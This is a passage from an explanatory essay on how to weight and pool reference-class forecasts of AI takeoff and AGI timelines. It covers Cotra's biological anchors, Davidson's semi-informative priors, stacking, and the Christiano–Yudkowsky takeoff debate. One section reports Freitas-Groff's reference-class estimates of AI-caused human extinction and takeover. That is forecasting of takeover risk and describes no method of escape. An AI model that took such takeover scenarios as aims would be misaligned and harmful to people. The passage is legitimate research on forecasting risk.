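The weighted average follows from the rules of probability if exactly one class gives the right figure and *w* is the probability that it is the evolution class. Suppose one surveyor says a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in ten trillion. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance of a collapse is about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which is far too low in this case.

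The geometric mean makes more sense for combining the opinions of people who have each thought about the same question. It gives extreme opinions more influence than the average does, which is useful if people are extreme only when they have good reason. If the technology figure fell from 5% to 0.5%, the average would fall only from 32.5% to about 30%, but the geometric mean would fall from 22% to 8%.

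The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people update on shared new evidence before or after pooling their views. Suppose both people learn something that is twice as likely if a jump is coming as it is otherwise. The pooled probability is then 36% in either order. With the average, the order matters unless the forecaster also updates the weights.

Even so, *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. In one of its examples, someone who knows nothing about a subject asks two experts, who answer 1% and 10%. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the person has no idea which expert to trust, the situation resembles that of the two surveyors, and the average seems the better choice.

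Multiplying the odds is appropriate when each forecast rests on independent evidence. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each moves to 60% after seeing evidence the others haven't. Both kinds of mean give 60%, the same as one person's forecast alone. Multiplying the odds gives 84%.

But multiplication needs a starting probability, the one a forecaster would give before considering either comparison. The two invented figures combine to 7% if the starting probability is 50%, and to 42% if it is 10%. If it is 5%, the technology class adds no information and the result is evolution's 60%. Forecasters have no agreed starting probability for a jump in AI. The two comparisons also aren't independent, since a belief that intelligence consists of many separate parts would affect how a forecaster reads both.

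### Cotra's anchors and Roodman's objection

The choice between averaging and multiplying came up in an influential AI forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report estimated how much computation 2020 methods would need to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cotra weighted six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity.

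| Hypothesis | What the required computation resembles | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain does from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Training with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks of hours or days | 30% |
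| Long horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains did from the first neurons to modern humans | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The evolution anchor, unlike the evolution class, is an amount of computation, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. A forecaster who relied on it would expect TAI to arrive late, but it implies nothing about whether AI will then improve in a jump.

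Cotra chose the weights by judgement, partly from the top down. She gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, because AI systems had already matched some animal skills with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She gave an 80% chance that the amount in the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, would be enough. After weighing the hypotheses that required less computation one by one, she got the remaining weights by subtraction, so evolution's 10% is the gap between 80% and 90%. Cotra could also see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third. If that person kept her 90%, the weight on the evolution anchor would rise from 10% to about 57%.

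An average fits this setup well because each weight is the probability that one hypothesis describes the smallest amount of computation that would work, and there is only one smallest amount. Cotra also assigned 10% probability to every anchor being too low, a possibility that many weighting schemes leave out.

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and disliked the averaging. He thought it threw away information, because all the frameworks were measuring the same thing and ought to agree. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions point by point and rescale the result to sum to one. If the distributions are bell curves, the combined curve is centred on an average of their centres, with more weight on the narrower curves, so it can peak where every original curve shows a low probability.

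Cotra's estimates show how much the choice between averaging and multiplying distributions matters. Her central figures are around 10³¹ operations for a short horizon and 10³⁸ for a long one. If we assume for simplicity that the two are equally likely and each has a standard deviation of a factor of 100, averaging gives a distribution with two peaks and a 25% chance that 10³¹ operations would be enough. Multiplying gives a single peak around 3 × 10³⁴ and reduces that chance to less than 1%.

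Several readers of Roodman's review objected that the anchors are competing hypotheses, not measurements. They seem to be right that the first TAI can't be both a system that needed only short tasks and one that needed long ones, so multiplying the two hypotheses describes something that can't happen. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient has either a cold or pneumonia wouldn't diagnose an illness halfway between the two.

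Roodman, though, cared less about the mechanical rule than about getting forecasters into the habit of asking how the frameworks might fit together. He ended up favouring a single model with two levels of learning. The lower level is the training of one network, which resembles an animal learning during its life. The upper level is the search for better designs, which AI researchers carry out for machines and evolution carried out for animals. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2013 that every record of past growth must fit one account of effort and results. For takeoff, this approach would mean looking for one account of progress that explains both why ships improve smoothly and how apes turned into engineers, and asking what it implies for AI.

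In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews Cotra's forecast, whose central date in the 2050s now seems about twenty years too late. The weights made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which was common to all the anchors. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Alexander can't tell whether the average landed near a sensible value because the method works or by luck. In a discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, someone who had once estimated the market for carbon-fibre car parts thought such work was useful in private but a mistake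 to publish with so many caveats.

### How weights and groupings change the takeoff figure

In the invented takeoff example, the weights matter much more than they did for Cotra, because with only two classes the effects of changing the weights don't cancel out. Moving the weight on evolution from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the geometric mean of odds from about 7% to 52%, and the arithmetic average from 10.5% to 54.5%. The pooling rule makes some difference, but at most weights it matters less than the choice of *w*.

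A forecaster can easily copy Cotra's allowance for "none of these" by giving, for example, 45% to each comparison and 10% to the possibility that AI resembles neither. The two comparisons then contribute 29.25 percentage points to the probability of a jump. Because the chance of a jump if neither comparison holds is unknown, the total could be anywhere from about 29% to 39%. That range still takes the 5% and the 60% as given.

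The grouping of cases is harder to handle, and it affects the other pooling rules as well as the average. Splitting technology into three classes (transport, weapons and computing), each still at 5% and with the same weight as evolution, lowers the average to 18.75% and the geometric mean from 22% to 11%. Multiplication does worst, because it counts the same record of technology as three separate pieces of evidence. With even starting odds, its result falls from 7% to about 0.02%.

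The usual remedy is to weight the broad groups first and then divide each group's weight among its members. Technology as a whole would get half the weight, each of its three parts would get a sixth, and the average would stay at 32.5%. Cotra did something similar with the three neural network hypotheses, which differ mainly in the length of the tasks. She treated the 80% as a total to divide between them and two anchors that require less compute. But a forecaster still has to choose technology and evolution as the broad groups, and someone else might start with "things humans designed", "things natural selection designed" and "things that spread by imitation". That scheme would give a third of the weight to human culture, which has no separate place in the first one.

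### Freitas-Groff's attempt with real data

The fullest attempt to weight actual reference classes for advanced AI is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). It estimates how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how much of the world's resources AI might control, so none of its figures is the probability of a jump. But Freitas-Groff had to make the same decisions as someone weighting comparisons for takeoff, and he shows them in a spreadsheet that readers can change.

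He began with equal weights, then reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another. He occasionally gave a class more weight because it seemed especially persuasive. The species class, which asks how often a newly intelligent species drives others extinct, got the most weight. Other threats that people have said could cause human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, came next, and the remaining classes got far less. His estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years were as follows.

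| Reference class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| All classes together | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The two overall figures come from the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100. In the species class, for example, the estimate depends on which species are counted. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, which gives 50% if the class includes only humans. But Freitas-Groff thinks other apes may also count as intelligent newcomers, and he knows of none that has caused an extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%,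 and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

With equal weights, those three figures have an arithmetic mean of 18.8% and a geometric mean of about 4%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figure, while the small figures greatly lower the geometric mean. The full list contains about 20 such estimates, ranging from zero to 67%, including one for the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest value. That is reasonable, but it means the 0.524% depends partly on the substituted values.

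Most of the spread comes from a disagreement about whether humans belong in a class of one, eight or 450. Those look like rival answers of which at most one is right, which favours the arithmetic mean (6.69%) over the geometric mean (0.524%). A reader who sees them as rough measurements of some general tendency of intelligent animals could defend the geometric mean. The species class implies a greater danger than earlier inventions do if we use the arithmetic mean, but only about a fifth as much if we use the geometric mean.

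Some of the inputs are also fragile. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the 3.94% for inventions comes largely from Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, as he acknowledges. The figures for AI systems so far contain an error, because the geometric mean of 0.139% is higher than the largest estimate listed for that class, 0.104%, which is impossible for a properly weighted mean. The listed maximum is more likely to be wrong than the mean, because it is the same for ten years as for fifty, although both means are about five times higher for fifty. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic and asks readers not to treat it as the last word.

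In the discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, someone suggested adding the extinction of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared as a reference class. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us. He found the evidence too unclear to include these extinctions as a class, but the rate was similar to the one he already had for species in general, so he gave the species class more weight. This is somewhat reasonable because the two comparisons support each other. But he adjusted the weight after seeing the result, and a less careful forecaster could do the same to favor whichever class agrees with them. Freitas-Groff regards the exercise as a starting point for further argument, and says his final probabilities are all higher than the ones it gives.

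He has three replies to the complaint about reference class tennis. First, some classes are more plausible than others, however many there are. Second, the spread of their estimates suggests a reasonable range. Third, listing the classes shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

The first reply restates the problem, because the players in a game of reference class tennis already disagree about which class is more plausible. The spread is informative only if the list of classes is reasonably complete. But the last reply is a good one, and it works without agreement on weights. In the takeoff example, the average exceeds 30% only if evolution gets more than 45% of the weight. Someone who says 40% and also dismisses the comparison with apes has made a mistake, or has a reason they haven't given. Freitas-Groff's example is that people should worry more about AI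 the more they rely on what humans did to other animals. His figures support this for humans alone and for the arithmetic mean, but not for the geometric mean of the whole class.

### Manheim's doubt about weights

A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* wanted a rational way to set the weights, but found too many possible classes to consider. For a question about one stock, any subset of all stocks over any period could serve as a reference class. With *N* stocks, there are 2ᴺ subsets for each period, so a forecaster can't sensibly spread probability over all of them. The classes that come to mind are those that past experience makes easy to recall, so the commenter suggested being less certain about the weights.

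Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but aren't the right answer. He argued that a forecaster needs a useful model, which then determines what the reference classes are for. If share prices follow a random walk, moving up and down in unpredictable steps, a forecaster doesn't need a class for Tesla's price, because the current price is known. The forecaster needs to estimate how large the steps will be. Similar shares can help with that, and so can the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on how much traders expect a share to move. Manheim said the choice of class matters much less once the model is in place. He also recalled that in forecasting tournaments he read the probabilities off option prices and easily beat superforecasters who had built their own models from past data.

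The equivalent for takeoff would be a model of how capability depends on factors such as computing power and research effort. A forecaster might use the history of technology to help estimate how quickly research gets harder, and the comparison of human and chimpanzee brains to help estimate how much ability a threefold or fourfold increase in size can add. These are separate inputs to the model, so the forecaster wouldn't need to weight the two comparisons by how closely each resembles AI. But random-walk models of share prices are based on decades of daily data, and no model of takeoff has comparable data. A forecaster who doesn't trust any such model still has to use weights.

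## Letting evidence set the weights

A forecaster can start with guessed weights and use evidence to improve them. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster gives each model a starting weight, which is the probability that the model is true, then raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted what happened.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) illustrates the method with a red button. God flips a coin in secret. If it lands heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it lands tails, the chance is 1%. Somebody presses the button once and hears nothing. The calculation has four steps:

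1. Choose starting weights. Heads and tails get 50% each, so the forecast before the first press was a 40.5% chance of a pop.
2. Find the probability of the observation under each model. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails.
3. Multiply each weight by that probability and rescale so the weights sum to one. This gives 0.10 for heads and 0.495 for tails, or 17% and 83% after rescaling.
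4. Average the forecasts with the new weights. The chance of a pop on the next press is now about 14%.

Davidson at first thought step 3 was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through the case of Alex, who thinks a button is equally likely to make a sound half the time or never. If Alex keeps his weights at 50% whatever he hears, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which makes the chance of at least one sound in three presses 58%. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing at least one can't be above 50%. Someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose money on overall. The same problem affects a forecaster who splits the weight evenly between technology and evolution and never changes it, provided the two classes imply different things about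 the years before takeoff.

### Davidson's forecast of when AGI will arrive

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson used the method to forecast when AGI will arrive rather than whether it will arrive in a jump. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years.

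If each year of research is a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, and Laplace's rule of succession implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. Setting it at 1/300 amounts to adding one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures to the record, where Laplace added one of each. If the first-trial probability is 1/*X*, the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is *m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*). For the 16 years to 2036, after 64 years of failure, that is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. If a forecaster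 chooses *X* by estimating how likely success was in, say, the first 20 years, the result barely depends on whether a trial is a year or a month.

Davidson used four reference classes to limit the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most informative |
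| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted somewhat for the failures that such a list leaves out. The limit from technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method, which would be flawed if it implied that several of ten such projects would succeed within a decade. Mathematics has the best data of the four, from an AI Impacts study of how long conjectures stayed open, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

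He did not find it useful to combine these figures with a formula. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, and thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The top of his range is above the 1/130 limit in the table, so he clearly treated the limits as rough guides.

He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or as a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so more trials fit into the years before 2036. The central forecast rises from 4% when each trial is a calendar year to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power.

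Davidson calls each combination of these choices an update rule. To combine the rules, he gave each a starting weight, then updated the weights on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. He says he set the starting weights "using intuition".

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| When to start counting failures | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on a late start | 20% on 1956, 80% on a late start |
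| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The evidence barely changed the weights in the low case because all three options had made it likely that AGI would not arrive by 2020. The calendar-year rule had implied a 94% chance of this, the research rule 90%, and impossibility 100%. The update changed their respective weights from 50%, 30% and 20% to 50%, 29% and 21%.

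Evidence matters more when the options differ widely. Suppose someone starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The absence of AGI by 2020 changes the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%, because a first-trial probability of 1/10 made AGI likely long before then. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay fixed.

Davidson's forecast passes the evidence test because anyone can calculate in advance how another year without AGI would change it. It does worse on the source test. Most of the gap between 1% and 18% comes from differing intuitions about the first-trial probability, the start date and the starting weights, and 64 years of evidence did not resolve those differences.

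### Davidson's 8% and the estimates of late 2026

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's method, puts his central forecast at about a 6% chance of AGI before 2030. Forecasts by people who follow AI closely are now far higher. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

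Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. Davidson's AGI has to match any human at virtually every task and be no more expensive, so it should come later. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious than Legg. He gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Full automation is arguably a higher bar than Davidson's, because AI would have to do the work as well as be capable of it.

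Definitions surely don't explain a difference this large, though. Davidson deliberately left out everything AI systems had achieved, and the only result his calculation uses is whether AGI exists yet. Another year without AGI therefore lowers the forecast, even if AI improved enormously during that year. He calculated that if there was still no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Faster growth in research or computing power than he assumed would raise the forecast, but a new ability would have no effect.

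Davidson knew about this limitation and offered the 8% as a starting point for readers to adjust using whatever else they knew. In 2021 he thought the adjustment for the next few years should be downward, since AI systems were still far from AGI. Legg's estimate implies a large upward adjustment. Bayesian updating can't use evidence that the models make no predictions about, and for AI that evidence turned out to matter far more than the evidence Davidson included.

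### Updating the invented takeoff forecast

The same four steps work for the invented chances of a jump, 5% from the technology class and 60% from the evolution class. With equal starting weights, the forecast is 32.5%. Suppose AI progress so far has been smooth, and that this had a probability of 0.9 under the technology class but only 0.5 under the evolution class, where a jump could have come at any time. The evolution class's new weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, and the forecast falls to about 25%.

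If there had been a jump instead, the probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.5. Evolution's weight would have risen to 0.83 and the forecast to 51%. A jump would have moved the forecast more than smooth progress does because it was less expected. The two possible forecasts average to the original 32.5% when weighted by how likely each outcome was beforehand, so a forecaster can't expect the evidence to raise or lower the forecast on average.

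But Yudkowsky and Soares expect progress to look smooth until AI reaches a threshold. If the threshold is late, the smooth progress so far also has a probability of 0.9 under the evolution class. The weights then stay equal and the forecast stays at 32.5%.

The choice between 0.5 and 0.9 depends on where the threshold might be. If it is equally likely to be at any of ten levels of capability, and AI has passed five of them without a jump, the probability of seeing no jump so far was 0.5. If there are fifty possible levels, it was 0.9. Nobody knows how many levels there are, so after seeing five smooth ones, a supporter of the evolution class could protect the theory from the evidence by picking fifty, and an opponent could just as easily pick ten to discredit it. To prevent this, both sides have to write down their probabilities before the data arrive.

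These calculations hold the 5% and 60% fixed. In full Bayesian model averaging, each model also updates its forecast as data come in, as Davidson's rules do after every failed year. A supporter of the evolution class would have to say whether five smooth levels make a jump at the sixth more likely, less likely or neither.

### Smooth and abrupt measures of AI in 2026

The two sides must also agree in advance on a measure, since AI progress in 2026 looks smooth on some and abrupt on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. That was faster than the trend, but five points is only about four months of progress at the old rate.

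Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, give a very different impression. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It's hard to say how many years of progress this represents, because the new test had no earlier trend. Extending a nearly flat line from scores near zero can make the jump equal almost any number of years. A percentage score can also stay near zero while models' abilities improve, then rise quickly once those abilities are good enough to finish a task.

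A supporter of the technology class can cite the index and a supporter of the evolution class can cite ARC-AGI-3, which repeats the problem of reference class tennis with benchmarks. They could agree on the index before seeing more results, but they would still need to define a jump. AI Impacts' minimum of ten years' progress would require a gain of about 140 points beyond the trend. Even people who expect a jump at some point may think one that large is unlikely in the next year. If a smooth year has a probability of 0.99 under the technology class and 0.9 under the evolution class (both numbers are invented), observing one lowers the forecast only from 32.5% to 31%. A lower threshold would make the test more informative, but it would also count events that have little to do with takeoff.

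Counting many benchmarks separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten of them are smooth and a forecaster treats each as an independent observation with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, evolution's weight falls below 0.3% and the forecast falls to 5.2%. But the same few models produce all ten sets of scores, so the ten results may carry little more information than one.

### When none of the models is true

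Even with good data, Bayesian model averaging has a problem if the true model isn't on the list, because it assumes that exactly one of the listed models produced all the data. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection". The weights are spread out only because we can't yet tell from the data which model is right, and as data accumulate, one model ends up with nearly all the weight.

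Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a group if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a model that predicts that the points inside it belong to the group. A majority vote among the three circles is always right. Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight towards whichever circle fits slightly better, so its predictions get worse with more data. This would happen even if one model were wrong 20% of the time and another 19.99%.

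The weights can shift quickly. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011), compare two classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) on 100 examples. If one gets 95 right and the other 94, the usual calculation gives the better one 17 times as much weight.

Monteith and colleagues propose applying Bayes' rule to mixtures of models, so that the data can favour a mixture over any single model. They trained ten decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, and formed 59,049 sets of weights for combining the trees' votes. Across 50 data sets, this method averaged 83.93% accuracy, compared with 82.37% for a single tree and 81.64% for Bayesian model averaging.

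The improvement is real but less general than the averages make it look. Three of the 50 data sets accounted for more than half of the gap between the two Bayesian methods. The lead over boosting, an older way of combining classifiers, was not statistically significant. All 50 data sets also had known answers to learn from.

Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "model combination" instead of "model averaging" when he recommended using many reference classes. In the discussion of *Model Combination and Adjustment*, someone asked what it could mean for more than one model to be correct. One suggestion was that several processes might operate at once. Another was that the truth might lie outside the list of models, and a mixture might come closer to it than any single model.

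Either could be true of takeoff, and many people who want to combine the two comparisons probably have a mixture of this kind in mind. But in Bayesian model averaging, a weight of 0.36 on evolution means a 36% chance that the evolution class is the right one, not that AI is 36% like evolution.

Stacking is another way to find a good mixture. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and notes the probability each model gives to the missing observation. The forecaster then chooses the weights that would have made the mixture's predictions best overall. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) recommends maximising the average of log(Σ *wₖpₖ*), where *wₖ* is the weight on model *k* and *pₖ* is the probability that model gave to the observation left out. The logarithm heavily penalises a mixture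 that gave a very low probability to something that happened.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose 20 AI abilities have arrived so far, four of them in a jump. Suppose also that the technology reference class implied a 5% chance of a jump for each ability, and the evolution class implied 60%.

| Method | Weight on evolution | Chance that the next ability arrives in a jump |
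|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging from equal weights | 2% | 6% |
| Stacking | 27% | 20% |

Jumps happened 20% of the time, and stacking weights the reference classes so that their combined forecast matches that rate. Bayesian model averaging picks technology because 5% fits the record less badly than 60% does. With 200 abilities and 40 jumps, its forecast would move even closer to 5%, although the true rate was still 20%.

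Stacking also handles regrouping better than Bayesian model averaging when the new classes make identical predictions. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and gave both methods eight models, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. When they added extra copies of the model centred on 4, Bayesian model averaging gave that model more weight and predicted worse. Stacking was essentially unaffected, because extra copies don't make any new mixture possible. A forecaster who split technology into military and civilian classes with identical predictions would see the same difference.

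Stacking is hard to apply to takeoff because there is so little data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and with one observation it can give absurd weights. The evolution class would get all the weight if the only case were human evolution, counted as a jump, and none if the only case were a smooth technology. A longer record of AI abilities would help, but using it to set weights for takeoff assumes that takeoff will resemble the arrival of a single ability, which is another choice of reference class.

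*Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out that data may come from a process that no weighted average of the models can match either. In the bell-curve example, giving 60% to the model centred on 3 and 40% to the one centred on 4 puts the centre at 3.4, but the resulting curve is about 11% too wide. In the takeoff forecast, no mixture of 5% and 60% can give a chance of 1% or 80%.

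### Reserving weight for neither class

A forecaster can get around this limit by giving some weight to the possibility that neither class is right, as Cotra did for her anchors. Davidson's option that AGI is impossible is easy to handle because, if it is true, every year is certain to pass without AGI. The option therefore gains a little weight each year that AGI doesn't arrive. If it starts at 20% and the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300, it reaches 23% by 2020.

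The possibility that neither class applies comes with no such prediction, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely smooth progress was in that case, and how likely a jump is now. Suppose the weights start at 10% on "neither" and 45% on each class, as before, and progress is then smooth, which again has a probability of 0.9 under one class and 0.5 under the other. Without those two estimates, the weight on "neither" could end up anywhere from zero to 14%, and the forecast probability of a jump could be anywhere from 21% to 35%.

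If we treat all outcomes as equally likely under "neither", the result depends on how we list them. If the list is "smooth" and "jump", smooth progress had a probability of 0.5 and the weight on "neither" falls from 10% to 7%. If the list is "smooth", "small jump", "large jump" and "decline", the probability was 0.25 and the weight falls to 4%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so this version fails the grouping test.

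A rough weight on "neither" is still useful as a warning that both classes may be wrong. Suppose AI stops improving for several years, and this had a 5% chance under each class but a 25% chance under "neither". The weight on "neither" would rise from 10% to 36%. The exact figure is unreliable, but a forecaster who had left the option out would have kept dividing all the weight between two classes that had both predicted poorly.

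Like Roodman, Yao and colleagues would ideally use a single model rather than weight separate ones. Their model would contain the others as special cases, though they admit that building it can take a lot of work. For takeoff, such a model might include a measure of how much AI's abilities depend on one shared core. It would predict the steady progress of the technology class when that measure is very low and the sudden threshold of the evolution class when it is very high. Someone would have to work out what the values in between imply for AI progress, but evidence could then test those predictions.

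## Matching AI to each comparison feature by feature

Averaging and updating both weight each comparison as a whole. But AI may resemble evolution in some ways and earlier technologies in others. Someone who has just moved house and wants to predict her heating bill has a similar problem. Her old bills reflect how warm she likes her rooms, while her new neighbours' bills reflect how much heat the building loses. She would do better to combine those two pieces of information than to average the bills.

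To match AI feature by feature, a forecaster lists the features that could cause or prevent a jump and asks whether AI is more like evolution or earlier technologies on each one. The forecaster then applies only the evidence from each class that depends on that feature. For example, if the human jump had a cause that AI lacks, it shouldn't raise the estimated chance of a jump in AI, even if brains and AI systems look similar in other ways.

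### Christiano's reply to the evolution argument

The best-known example is Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length and criticises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano accepts that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees in a short time, but he doubts that this reveals much about intelligence, because evolution was not steadily selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating shared knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. Once such abilities became advantageous, they could improve quickly.

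Christiano thinks natural selection missed these changes partly because it doesn't favor skills that only distant descendants will need. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains enormously. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to make such improvements along the way and usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. His smooth takeoff would still be very fast, and Ngo notes that it is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

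The relevant feature here is whether anyone is selecting for the ability. Christiano expects steady progress on whatever people try to improve, and sudden changes in everything else. AI Impacts' historical survey fits this fairly well, since large jumps were common in its trends in product features but absent from its few trends in how well a product does its main job.

The survey's transatlantic speed record is an awkward case for Christiano. It jumped once aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing, although people surely wanted fast crossings before then. Selecting for usefulness doesn't prevent a jump if a product is useless for some task until it is nearly good enough.

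Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from human evolution. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the explanation has a 25% chance of being true if intelligence has no general tendency to jump. The human jump then had at least a 25% chance without the tendency and at most a 100% chance with it, so observing the jump can multiply the odds of the tendency by at most four. A forecaster might start from the technology class's invented 5% and assume that AI will jump only if intelligence has this tendency. The human case can then raise the forecast to about 17% at most. To reach the evolution class's 60%, the forecaster would have to give Christiano's explanation a chance of 3.5% or less.

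### Yudkowsky's and Ngo's criticisms

Yudkowsky answers the essay line by line in an online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agrees that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. But he calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because Christiano goes from "the circumstances were different" to "progress will probably be smooth" without working out what the new circumstances imply.

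Yudkowsky also thinks part of the evolutionary lesson still holds. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If a few genes separate chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear plants, then a small change in design can make a mind far more general. He argues that this is true of possible minds regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

Christiano already grants much of this, since his argument relies on simple changes to chimpanzees having large effects. The two men disagree about whether developers would find such changes early, while each one still adds only a little. This question is much narrower than whether AI is like evolution, and the history of AI offers some evidence about it. A forecaster could look for simple ideas that researchers ignored for years, and check how much each one improved AI systems when somebody used it.

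Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He says both estimates are hard to define meaningfully.

For the claim about animals, Ngo considers three reasons why chimpanzees lack anything like human culture:

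| Possible main reason | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

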